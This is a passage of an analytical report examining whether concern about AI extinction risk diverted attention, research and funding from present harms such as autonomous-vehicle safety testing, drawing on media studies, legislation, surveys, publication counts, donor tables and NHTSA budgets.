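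In a Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders read articles and sorted them by the kind of risk they discussed. Articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks increased modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. The sample was small, with only 11 long-term cases in a breakdown by affiliation, so it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

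*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a larger comparison of six world regions, reports that existential risks had their largest share of AI coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. In Europe, 52.2% of articles covered societal risks and 34.3% covered legal risks and threats to rights. An article could count toward more than one category.

These percentages put a rough limit on how much coverage of existential risk displaced coverage of societal risks in the European press. If every article about existential risk had replaced one about societal risks, the share of articles covering societal risks would have fallen from 61.2% to 52.2%, a loss of about 15%. The actual loss was probably smaller, because some articles covered both subjects and some of the articles about existential risk must have replaced articles about something else. This calculation assumes that each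 article displaces at most one other. It also doesn't account for prominence, and a front-page article about existential risk could matter more to a politician than several articles about bias further back.

The balance of coverage also depends on where a newspaper is published. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and reports statistically significant national differences for every type of risk except privacy and security. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage. The study sorts articles using a Massachusetts Institute of Technology taxonomy with one broad category for AI system failures, which covers both AI that pursues its own goals and AI that is unreliable. Stories about a rogue superintelligence and a robotaxi that failed to detect a pedestrian could therefore count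 as the same kind of risk, and the results would not show a shift in coverage from one to the other.

### An executive order and a summit

Two events in the autumn of 2023 suggest opposite conclusions about officials. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October, covered privacy and other present harms along with larger dangers. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found critics who thought the order would be hard to enforce or paid too little attention to how companies build AI, but none who said it neglected present harms. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

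Days later, Britain held its AI Safety Summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers said they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or automation, which they considered "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own laws.

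Grunewald thinks that the summit is some evidence of crowding out, but that the executive order is stronger evidence against it. An international meeting has good reason to focus on dangers no country can handle alone, just as an environmental summit is more likely to be about climate change than litter.

Arguably, the summit should count for more than the executive order. Drafters can add a section on catastrophic risk to an order without deleting the one on bias, so a broad order doesn't prove that attention is plentiful. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, and existential risk took most of them at this one. But Britain might not have held the summit without the concern about advanced AI, in which case the three roundtables on existential risk took nothing from present harms. The summit could still have used up time that ministers and their staff would otherwise have spent on domestic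 AI policy, but we can't tell from its agenda.

Later hosts chose a broader agenda. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and included public-interest AI and the future of work among its themes. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and organized it around "people, planet and progress". The emphasis changed within two years, at least at these summits. This counts against the fear, expressed by Bareis and colleagues, that early stories about catastrophe would lock governments into one set of priorities.

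### Bills and the views of local officials

American legislators proposed many more AI bills in 2023, the year of the alarm about AI catastrophe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. It also reports that state legislators introduced 191 bills, an increase of 440%, which implies about 35 the year before.

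The states enacted 14 of those bills in 2023, and most concerned particular uses of AI. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas passed laws on AI in law enforcement, six states limited its use in profiling people, and three restricted generated images or deepfakes in political advertising. Other laws set up groups to study AI. None of the laws Hatz and colleagues describe is about extinction or vehicles. Grunewald similarly lists bipartisan bills in Congress from the second half of 2023 on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and privacy.

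So alarm about extinction did not stop legislators from taking up present harms. It may even have encouraged them, but ChatGPT explains the bills equally well, since it made both the alarm and the bills more likely. The number of bills is also a poor measure of how scarce legislators' time is. A member of Congress can introduce a bill with little effort, while committee hearings and votes take up time that other bills need. Only about 7% of the state bills became law, and attention to extinction could have delayed some of the others without changing the number introduced.

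Hatz and colleagues also asked officials what they expected from AI. They surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in April and May 2022, and another 504 between May 9 and June 20, 2023. The second survey began just after Hinton left Google and was still running when the extinction statement came out, so officials answered it when alarm about AI was near its height.

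These officials' expectations did not change significantly between the two surveys on any question about AI's effects. They should have improved if the alarm had made the officials less worried about ordinary harms. In the two surveys combined, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 59% expected more political polarization. Support for government regulation rose, especially among Republicans. In the combined surveys, 72% favored rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52% favored checks for bias in AI that helps employers make decisions.

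These results fit the experiments on the general public and have some of the same limits. Hatz and colleagues didn't ask officials about extinction or have them rank harms against each other. Each official answered only about half the questions on AI's effects, so the surveys could have missed a small change. And 57% of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so few of them had to choose between AI risks in their own work.

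The survey includes no question about testing autonomous vehicles. The nearest result is that 51% expected AI to improve local transportation and infrastructure. Hatz and colleagues know of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' views on AI. In it, Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about adopting autonomous vehicles and other technologies, not about how much effort to spend on checking them.

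### How much research is about safety

The first step in judging whether concern about extinction has taken researchers away from present harms is to count how many work on each. The available counts vary widely because they are based on different definitions of AI safety.

The broadest count of AI safety research comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University. It estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The annual number more than quadrupled, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly, and safety made up only about 2% of it. Semafor had earlier reported the same share from ETO's first count.

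ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, in real conditions. The definition covers research on unwanted bias, explanations of AI decisions, resistance to attack, and the alignment of AI with human values, as well as testing and validation of systems where people will use them. Purely theoretical arguments about fairness usually don't qualify, and neither does most privacy research. ETO's staff labeled a sample of articles by hand, then trained a program to classify the rest from English titles and abstracts. They describe the totals as estimates.

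Under such a broad definition, growth in "AI safety" isn't evidence that research on extinction is taking over the field, because the total includes work on both bias and superintelligence. Newer ETO figures show that the annual number of articles with an American author rose by 66% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 365% for China and 1,481% for India. Americans and Britons led the public campaign about extinction, so the campaign probably doesn't explain most of this growth, although India and China may simply have had more room to expand.

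A narrower definition gives a very different trend. A language model classified the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026, using separate categories for the safety of advanced AI, fairness, and general reliability. It classified 4.2% of the papers as advanced AI safety, and the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. A narrow definition can therefore produce a larger share than a broad one if the count is limited to conferences where the subject is popular.

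Two facts make it hard to read that rise as the shift the critics fear. Most papers at these conferences are about making AI more capable, so the new safety researchers may have come from that work rather than from fairness. They also seem to be mostly ordinary machine learning researchers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to an organization or funder that specializes in AI safety, but by 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Many of the papers were about understanding how models work or defending them from attack, which researchers can pursue without being worried about extinction.

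### Safety papers and ethics papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted safety and ethics papers separately. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

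The share of AI research that counts as safety research depends on how safety is defined. If only the 2,874 papers count, the share is 2.8%. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a definition that covers all work aimed at reducing harm from AI. Under that definition, most or all of the 6,442 papers would count, and the share would be about 6.3%. They point out that the choice of definition also influences whom politicians treat as experts and which projects compete for the same grants.

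Safety and ethics had nearly equal totals, so work on present harms was still appearing at these conferences in 2025. But the totals depend on the choice of conferences, since two of the twelve specialize in ethics and only one in the security and trustworthiness of machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps, fewer than the 21.5% connected when the researchers assigned the camp labels at random.

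Roytburg and Miller describe this as a schism, but some of their figures suggest a less dramatic split. Just over half of these authors, 2,328 out of 4,564, had matched both kinds of keyword in their published work. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. With random camp labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, whatever they write about.

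The separation between the camps could support either side of the argument about distraction. If safety and ethics attract different people, as Krakovna believed, then growth in one need not shrink the other. But a co-authorship network shows where researchers ended up, but not what they would otherwise have studied. Bristow and colleagues describe a complaint among ethics researchers that the safety camp is better at recruiting college students. Testing that would require following students from before they chose a subject.

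### What the papers are about

A paper with "safety" in its title may have nothing to do with extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large academic databases in November 2023. They looked for terms such as "machine learning" together with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for building, training, running or removing a system. They also followed references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the nearly 2,800 results and sorted them by the risks the papers addressed.

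| Type of risk | Papers |
|---|---|
| Noisy or unusual data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 |
| Badly specified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration by a learning system | 54 |
| Deliberate attacks | 49 |
| Changing conditions | 47 |
| Undesirable behavior | 20 |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the smallest group, and some papers appear in more than one group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research largely continues older kinds of safety engineering. Their method helps produce that result, because the search term "robust" brings in a great deal of ordinary machine learning, and they mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the writing about extinction appears.

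A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), added papers from individual researchers and from 35 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and institutes that concentrate on existential risk. It compared the resulting 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. The totals are similar because of the choice of sources, so they don't measure the two fields' sizes.

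One author read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels. Even with the additional organizations, the most common risk label for safety papers was poor modeling choices, used 282 times. The label for AI that seeks power or resources as a means to other goals was used 120 times, and the one for AI that improves itself 37 times. For ethics papers, the label for biased automated decisions was used 843 times. Small differences between these counts mean little because only one person assigned the labels, working from summaries, but fears about runaway AI clearly did not dominate the safety papers.

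Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a program to measure how similar the papers' titles and abstracts were in meaning. The two fields became more alike over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. If concern about catastrophe had been pulling ethics researchers away from their own subjects, one would expect ethics papers to have moved toward safety papers instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may recently have made all papers sound more alike, which could account for part of the change.

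Researchers' concerns seem similarly mixed. According to Hatz and colleagues' summary of the largest survey of AI researchers, respondents thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both real possibilities. The risks that concerned them most included misinformation, growing inequality and authoritarian control, so taking catastrophe seriously evidently doesn't require ignoring nearer dangers.

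### Where vehicle validation fits

None of these publication counts has a separate category for validating autonomous vehicles. ETO's definition should include such work, because it covers validation in real conditions and uses autonomous cars to illustrate a system's intended function. ETO's list of the companies that publish most on AI safety includes Robert Bosch, a major car-parts supplier, with 93 articles, and Baidu, which operates robotaxis in China, with 76. Some of those articles may be about vehicles, but the list doesn't show how many.

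Both studies by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh exclude papers that apply to only one field, such as electrical grids, unless they offer more general lessons. That rule would remove much of the research on testing cars. In the 2025 review, only seven of the 383 papers involved real-world testing. The 2026 study used its label for the risks of putting AI into robots and other physical machines 154 times and its label for developing safety cases 25 times, but neither label is specific to vehicles.

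The twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's data cover machine learning, language processing, ethics and security, but not robotics or transportation, where many vehicle engineers publish. Someone who left vehicle testing to work on superintelligence would therefore appear in the data as a new safety researcher, with no record of their earlier work.

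## Where the money has gone

Spending is better documented than career choices. Four groups pay for most of this work: donors worried about catastrophe, donors worried about present harms, companies that build driverless cars, and governments. Their figures are hard to compare, because one may be a five-year pledge and another an annual budget, and hardly any list vehicle testing separately. But the amounts differ so much that even rough figures are enough to rule out some versions of the distraction claim.

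### Donors worried about catastrophe

Thirteen funders appear in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a website for funding AI safety projects, last updated on November 1. Most of them give mainly to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025, and the estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
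|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
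| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | $7 million | $33 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (mostly training and recruiting people), with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher because it combines the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which gave $85 million to work on global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's own figure instead would make the 2025 total about $508 million.

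Other rows also include money for purposes besides AI catastrophe. Longview advises wealthy donors, and its giving in 2025 included work on nuclear weapons, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Macroscopic's $100 million covers everything it supports, including animal welfare. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, lists four areas for the OpenAI Foundation program that Manifund counts: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, which are a present harm.

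The 2026 figures are much less certain than the 2025 ones. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate. In June the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under Zaremba's program, but by November it had not published a list of them. It also expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but that total covers medical research, jobs and community programs as well as AI safety.

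Some money appears in the table twice because funders give through one another, as when the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture, and for 2025 they do look small. Adding in what nonprofits receive would count much more money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists three of the table's funders among one research group's main supporters. When the bulletin's table is copied into a spreadsheet, its footnote numbers can also run into the amounts.

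The table leaves out what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models, as well as computing time worth $250 million that the chipmaker Nvidia promised to safety and security researchers over five years. It also omits the Future of Life Institute, whose $7.1 million in grants for 2025 is too little to affect the total.

About 95% of the 2025 money came through organizations that existed before the alarm of 2023. This is weak evidence against diversion, because a foundation that had switched from present harms to extinction risk would probably appear in the table as a newcomer. But new donors could be giving through an adviser such as Longview, in which case they would not appear.

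### Whether other causes lost out at Coefficient

Coefficient Giving's accounts are a partial test of whether AI has displaced other causes within one foundation. Its total giving grew by more than 50% in 2025, and Manifund reports that the total passed $1 billion. The increase was therefore at least $333 million. Commitments to AI rose by $183 million, and those to biosecurity rose by $35 million to $65 million. If these figures are comparable, funding for Coefficient's other causes rose by at least $115 million in total. Part of the growth came from outside donors, whose contributions more than doubled to over $200 million.

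Funding for global health, the cause AI seems most likely to have displaced among these donors, also appears to be growing. Coefficient said in September 2026 that it was significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the charity evaluator GiveWell credits a decision by Coefficient with helping it expand beyond the $418 million in grants it made in 2025.

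Some of Coefficient's spending on AI may end up paying for malaria nets. When it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it now normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy work could affect. The charity says on its website that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

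Global health might have received still more if nobody at Coefficient had feared AI. But Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. If so, its AI grants are not currently taking money its other programs could spend, though that could change if its AI giving keeps tripling.

### Donors worried about present harms

If alarm about extinction had drained money from work on present harms, small nonprofits that depend on a few foundations would have been among the first to suffer. Grunewald's 2023 essay lists grants from two major American funders, the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, to three such groups. They are the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. Dividing each grant by its length makes the years easier to compare:

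| Donor and recipient | Granted in 2021 | Granted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years ($0.11 million a year) | $1.33 million over 3 years ($0.44 million a year) |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years ($0.33 million a year) | $1.10 million over 2 years ($0.55 million a year) |
| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30 million, length not given | none listed |
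| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $0.50 million over 2 years ($0.25 million a year) |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00 million over 2 years ($0.50 million a year) | none listed |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years ($0.10 million a year) | $0.35 million over 2 years ($0.18 million a year) |

Whenever a foundation gave to the same group in both 2021 and 2023, the later grant was worth more per year. The Algorithmic Justice League also gained a second donor, but two of the 2021 grants have no successor in the list. The grants totaled $3.1 million in 2021 and $3.3 million in 2023.

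So the two foundations kept funding these groups while the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the extinction statement. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, so its staff may have decided before the alarm began. Grunewald accepts this and concludes only that the worst and most immediate effects people might have feared did not happen.

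A much larger sum followed in November 2023, when ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. It is unclear how much of this was new. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* describes the foundations as "collectively contributing" the money, whereas MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes them as "already investing" it. Grunewald also noted that the pledge had no timeline. At least one participant did not see the two kinds of risk as competing. In Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, Michele Jawando, then a senior vice president there, spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

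In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the donors in Manifund's table gave in 2025. The comparison is lopsided because Manifund tries to cover its whole field, while many foundations, universities and governments outside Humanity AI also pay for work on present harms.

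MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* sets out the coalition's five priorities, and the one on security calls for holding companies to the highest standards in everything from driverless cars to lending decisions. None of the money the coalition has awarded so far has gone to vehicle safety. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, from May 2026, lists the first $8 million from the coalition's shared fund. Ten organizations, including DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Pulitzer Center, received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project that will discuss AI with communities in public libraries.

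The other $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced in September and closed to applicants on October 21. It covered education, labor and culture, but not security, the priority that mentions driverless cars. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also excludes research-only projects. An engineer could therefore not have applied for money just to analyze crash data, although a taxi drivers' union worried about robotaxis could have applied under labor.

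The individual foundations also make their own grants toward the $500 million. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced one set in February 2026. With the $8 million from the shared fund, identifiable grants totaled $18 million about a year after the launch, or less than 4% of the pledge. The other members may have given much more without naming the coalition.

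These grants suggest that vehicle validation might have received little even if the money had not gone to catastrophic risk. Even the donors who care most about present harms, and who name driverless cars as a concern, have put little or nothing into testing them so far. Given another $100 million, they would probably have spent most of it on workers, schools, journalism and civil rights.

### What Waymo's investors paid for

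Car companies and their investors deal in much larger sums. In February 2026, Waymo announced in *Accelerating our global growth* that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, was to provide $13 billion of that, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Waymo said it would use the money to enlarge its fleet and staff and to begin service in more cities. It planned to prepare for more than 20 in 2026, including Tokyo and London.

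The $16 billion is for the whole company, and Waymo did not say how much of it would pay for validation. The amount would be difficult to define, because the same mile of driving can carry a passenger, collect training data and add to the safety record. Engineers may also use the same simulator both to improve the software and to test it.

Waymo has a commercial reason to pay for safety evidence, though. It used its crash record to attract investors and described it as the foundation for the new funding round. A company with weaker results would have less reason to pay for a study that made them public.

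Alphabet is also one of the few organizations that could move money directly between the two kinds of work. It owns most of Waymo and all of Google DeepMind, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023. Less than three years later, Alphabet reportedly invested $13 billion in Waymo, so concern about superintelligence is unlikely to have reduced its interest in driverless cars or left Waymo short of money. We can't tell from the investment how Alphabet divides its safety researchers.

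### What the government spends

The sums at NHTSA, the federal car-safety agency, are far smaller. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists $223 million for its vehicle safety account in fiscal year 2025, $200 million in 2026, and a request for $211.9 million in 2027. The account pays for setting and enforcing safety standards, investigating defects, research, and regulating fuel economy.

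The requested increase for 2027 is misleading. Administrative costs would rise by $21 million, partly because the transportation department is centralizing services such as information technology. That would leave $57 million for rulemaking, enforcement, research and other programs, down from $66.2 million in 2026 and about a quarter less than the $76.6 million in 2025.

NHTSA spent $37.9 million of its regular funding on vehicle safety research in 2025 and received $36.6 million for 2026. The 2021 infrastructure law added $65.9 million for 2025 and $70 million for 2026. The 2026 supplement may turn out smaller, because the budget also moves $129 million of the law's money into the regular vehicle safety account and doesn't list the programs that lose it. The supplement ends after 2026, and research funding for 2027 depends on a transportation law that Congress has yet to pass. If Congress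 doesn't replace the supplement, the vehicle research budget could fall by about two thirds.

Automated driving has no budget line of its own. The same research money also funds work on crash-test dummies, battery fires, cybersecurity, driver-assistance systems, child seats and other subjects. The automated driving program is supposed to develop ways to evaluate automated driving systems and check whether existing tools suit new vehicle designs. A regulator would need that kind of expertise to judge a safety case.

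The transportation department also has a small Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence. White House budget documents (2026) and an earlier budget show that it committed about $8 million in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. The estimate for 2026 is about $4 million, and there is nothing for 2027.

These figures leave out public programs for testing driverless vehicles in Europe and Japan, so they understate what governments spend worldwide. Governments also pay for work on the most capable AI models, sometimes together with private donors. According to Manifund, Britain's AI Security Institute has a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Adding that fund to the donors' total would count some of the same money twice.

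### How much difference the money could have made

The four streams compare as follows:

| Stream | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors worried about catastrophe | $566 million in 2025, about $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Gifts, including some estimates and some money for other risks | Manifund |
| Donors worried about present harms | $500 million over five years from 2025 | One coalition's pledge, most of it not yet traceable to grants | MacArthur Foundation |
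| Waymo | $16 billion in February 2026 | Investment in the whole company | Waymo |
| NHTSA's vehicle safety research | $104 million in 2025 | All vehicle research, including the infrastructure supplement | NHTSA |

An extreme case shows the most that diversion could have cost Waymo. Suppose that without concern about catastrophe, every dollar the donors in Manifund's table gave in 2025 would have gone to Waymo. The company would then have had this much more, as a share of its latest funding round:

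$566 million / $16 billion = 3.5%

Counting other developers' budgets as well would make the share smaller. All the grants in Manifund's AI safety database, which goes back about two decades, added up to $3.5 billion by November 2026, or 22% of what Waymo raised in one round. That total includes rough estimates where the public record has gaps, according to *Announcing Trace*.

The 3.5% figure compares one year of donations with money that Waymo may spend over several years. If the round lasts two years, Waymo would have $8 billion a year to spend, and the 2025 donations would equal 7% of that. The donations expected for 2026 would equal 23%, which is no longer trivial. But the comparison assumes that all of the donations would otherwise have gone to driverless cars, and nothing in the donors' records suggests that.

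Validation is only part of what Waymo does, so the donations look larger when compared with validation spending alone. Waymo doesn't publish that figure, but if it were, for illustration, 5% of the round, it would be $800 million, and the 2025 donations would equal 71% of it. Even so, a company that can raise $16 billion could easily fund another $100 million of testing. If Waymo tests too little, a lack of donations is a less likely reason than its priorities or the absence of a rule requiring more.

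The comparison is different for regulators and independent testers. The donors' $566 million was two and a half times NHTSA's entire vehicle safety account for 2025. It was 15 times the agency's regular vehicle research budget that year, and more than five times that budget with the infrastructure supplement included. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, more than NHTSA's vehicle safety account receives in a year. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, is over four times NHTSA's regular annual budget for vehicle research.

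Even a small diverted share could therefore matter. If a fifth of the 2025 donations would otherwise have gone to nearer-term safety, and a twentieth of that to vehicles, as in the earlier illustration of the diversion formula, vehicle validation lost $5.7 million. That sum would be negligible for Waymo, but it equals 15% of NHTSA's regular vehicle research budget and several times what the transportation department's center for automated systems spent in 2025. It would also have made a large difference to independent testers such as Liu and colleagues.

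NHTSA probably would not have received the money, because Congress decides how much the agency can spend. A foundation that wanted better validation would have had to pay outside testers or people who campaign for a bigger federal budget. Donors worried about catastrophe have shown that paying outside testers can work in their own field. Coefficient is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests AI models. Vehicle safety also has an outside tester, IIHS, but insurers fund it.

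These figures rule out one version of the distraction claim, that philanthropy for catastrophic risk has left driverless-car companies short of money for testing. Independent testing could still have lost funding, and it costs little enough for a few million dollars to matter. But that could have happened only if some donor had been willing to pay for independent vehicle tests.

### Whether money or people left vehicle safety

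None of the grant records and announcements described here shows a funder leaving vehicle safety for catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence that no money was diverted, because few of these funders seem to have paid for vehicle safety before. Foundations also rarely announce what they decided against, so there would usually be no public record of a program officer choosing a study of superintelligence over one of robotaxis.

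Small sums do cross between the two camps. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. These meetings bring together scientists from different countries to reduce the risks of AI, and their public statements have focused on catastrophe. In the other direction, the Future of Life Institute gave $1.95 million in 2025 to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name covers both camps. The Packard grants are the closest these records come to showing diversion, and there is no sign that the money would otherwise have gone to autonomous vehicles.

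Donors can also draw people away from other work without reducing its funding. BlueDot Impact, a training organization and one of the smaller funders in Manifund's table, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. By November 2026 it had made 95 of these grants, totaling $5.7 million, or about $59,000 each. Coefficient, which supports BlueDot, also encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for the best candidates.

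Some of those candidates could have been useful to vehicle safety. FAR.AI, for example, plans to develop safety cases for advanced AI, and engineers who can write or judge a safety case are already scarce in the car industry. Losing ten of them to AI labs and nonprofits might hurt vehicle validation more than losing a few million dollars. Neither BlueDot's totals nor Coefficient's account shows what recruits did before, and most may have come from software companies, universities or other parts of AI research.

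Between 2025 and 2026, NHTSA's vehicle safety account fell by $23 million and the agency lost staff, while donations to AI safety more than tripled. The increase in donations did not require a cut to NHTSA, because the donations came from private donors and the agency's funding came from Congress. Concern about catastrophe could have reduced NHTSA's budget only by changing what politicians wanted to fund.

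Fear of superintelligence is an unlikely reason for the proposed cuts to the transportation budget. In 2025, when a House subcommittee advanced a bill that would have cut NHTSA's funding, Consumer Reports and other safety groups urged Congress to reject the cuts. The Trump administration requested a department-wide reduction for 2026, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation Funding* attributes to plans to cancel programs for electric-car chargers and cut infrastructure grants. For 2027 the administration asked for 23% less than Congress had provided the year before. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes that mainly to the end of advance funding under the infrastructure law, including $12.9 billion in grants for Amtrak and other railroads.

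## What has shaped oversight of autonomous vehicles in the United States and Britain

No federal rule in the United States requires a company to show that its software drives safely before it puts a driverless car on the road. Angwin blamed this partly on officials' interest in extinction risk, but there was no such rule before that interest arose either, and there are several other possible causes. Britain's government, by comparison, did more than most to publicize the dangers of advanced AI, and it passed a law on autonomous vehicles at about the same time.

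### How the American system works

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover a car's equipment and how well it protects people in a crash. The manufacturer certifies that each model meets them, and NHTSA does not approve the model before it goes on sale. The agency tests some vehicles afterward, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. States license drivers, write traffic laws and decide whether a driverless car needs a permit.

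If a company installs its software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, the car can meet every federal standard, and the company needs no federal permission to run it without a driver. A car built without those controls conflicts with standards that assume a human driver, so its maker must ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles in 12 months. Federal regulators therefore review missing controls before a car carries paying passengers, but they review how the software drives only after something has gone wrong.

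State rules fill part of the gap, but each applies only within its own state. When California took away Cruise's permit in 2023, the company could still legally have carried passengers in Arizona, Texas and Tennessee. States also tend to act after failures. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) introduced its coverage of a new Texas law by describing a Waymo that had tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and another that had driven into flood water.

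### Before the alarm of 2023

The federal government's first detailed policy, from 2016, relied on voluntary guidance. The US Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles*, a web page archived in early 2017, describes a 15-point "Safety Assessment" for developers and a model policy for the states. The replacement, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, put more weight on avoiding unnecessary government barriers to progress.

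Congress came close to passing a law at about the same time. In September 2017 the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. It would have made companies submit safety assessments, stopped states from regulating the vehicles' design or performance, and allowed far more exemptions. A Senate committee approved a similar bill the next month. Several Democratic senators thought it too weak on safety, and trial lawyers objected that companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration. The bill died at the end of 2018 without a vote of the full Senate.

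In March 2018 an Uber test car with a human safety driver behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. In November 2019 it criticized NHTSA for leaving safety assessments voluntary and recommended making them compulsory.

NHTSA asked for comments in December 2020 on a possible federal framework for the safety of driving software, but no rule followed. In June 2021 the agency ordered companies to report crashes, which gave it its first systematic source of information about them. Before that, it had learned of such crashes from news reports, the police or the companies. A March 2022 rule adapted crash-protection standards to cars without a driver's seat. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained to Tesla in 2022 about its driver-assistance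 features.

### From the Cruise crash to the present

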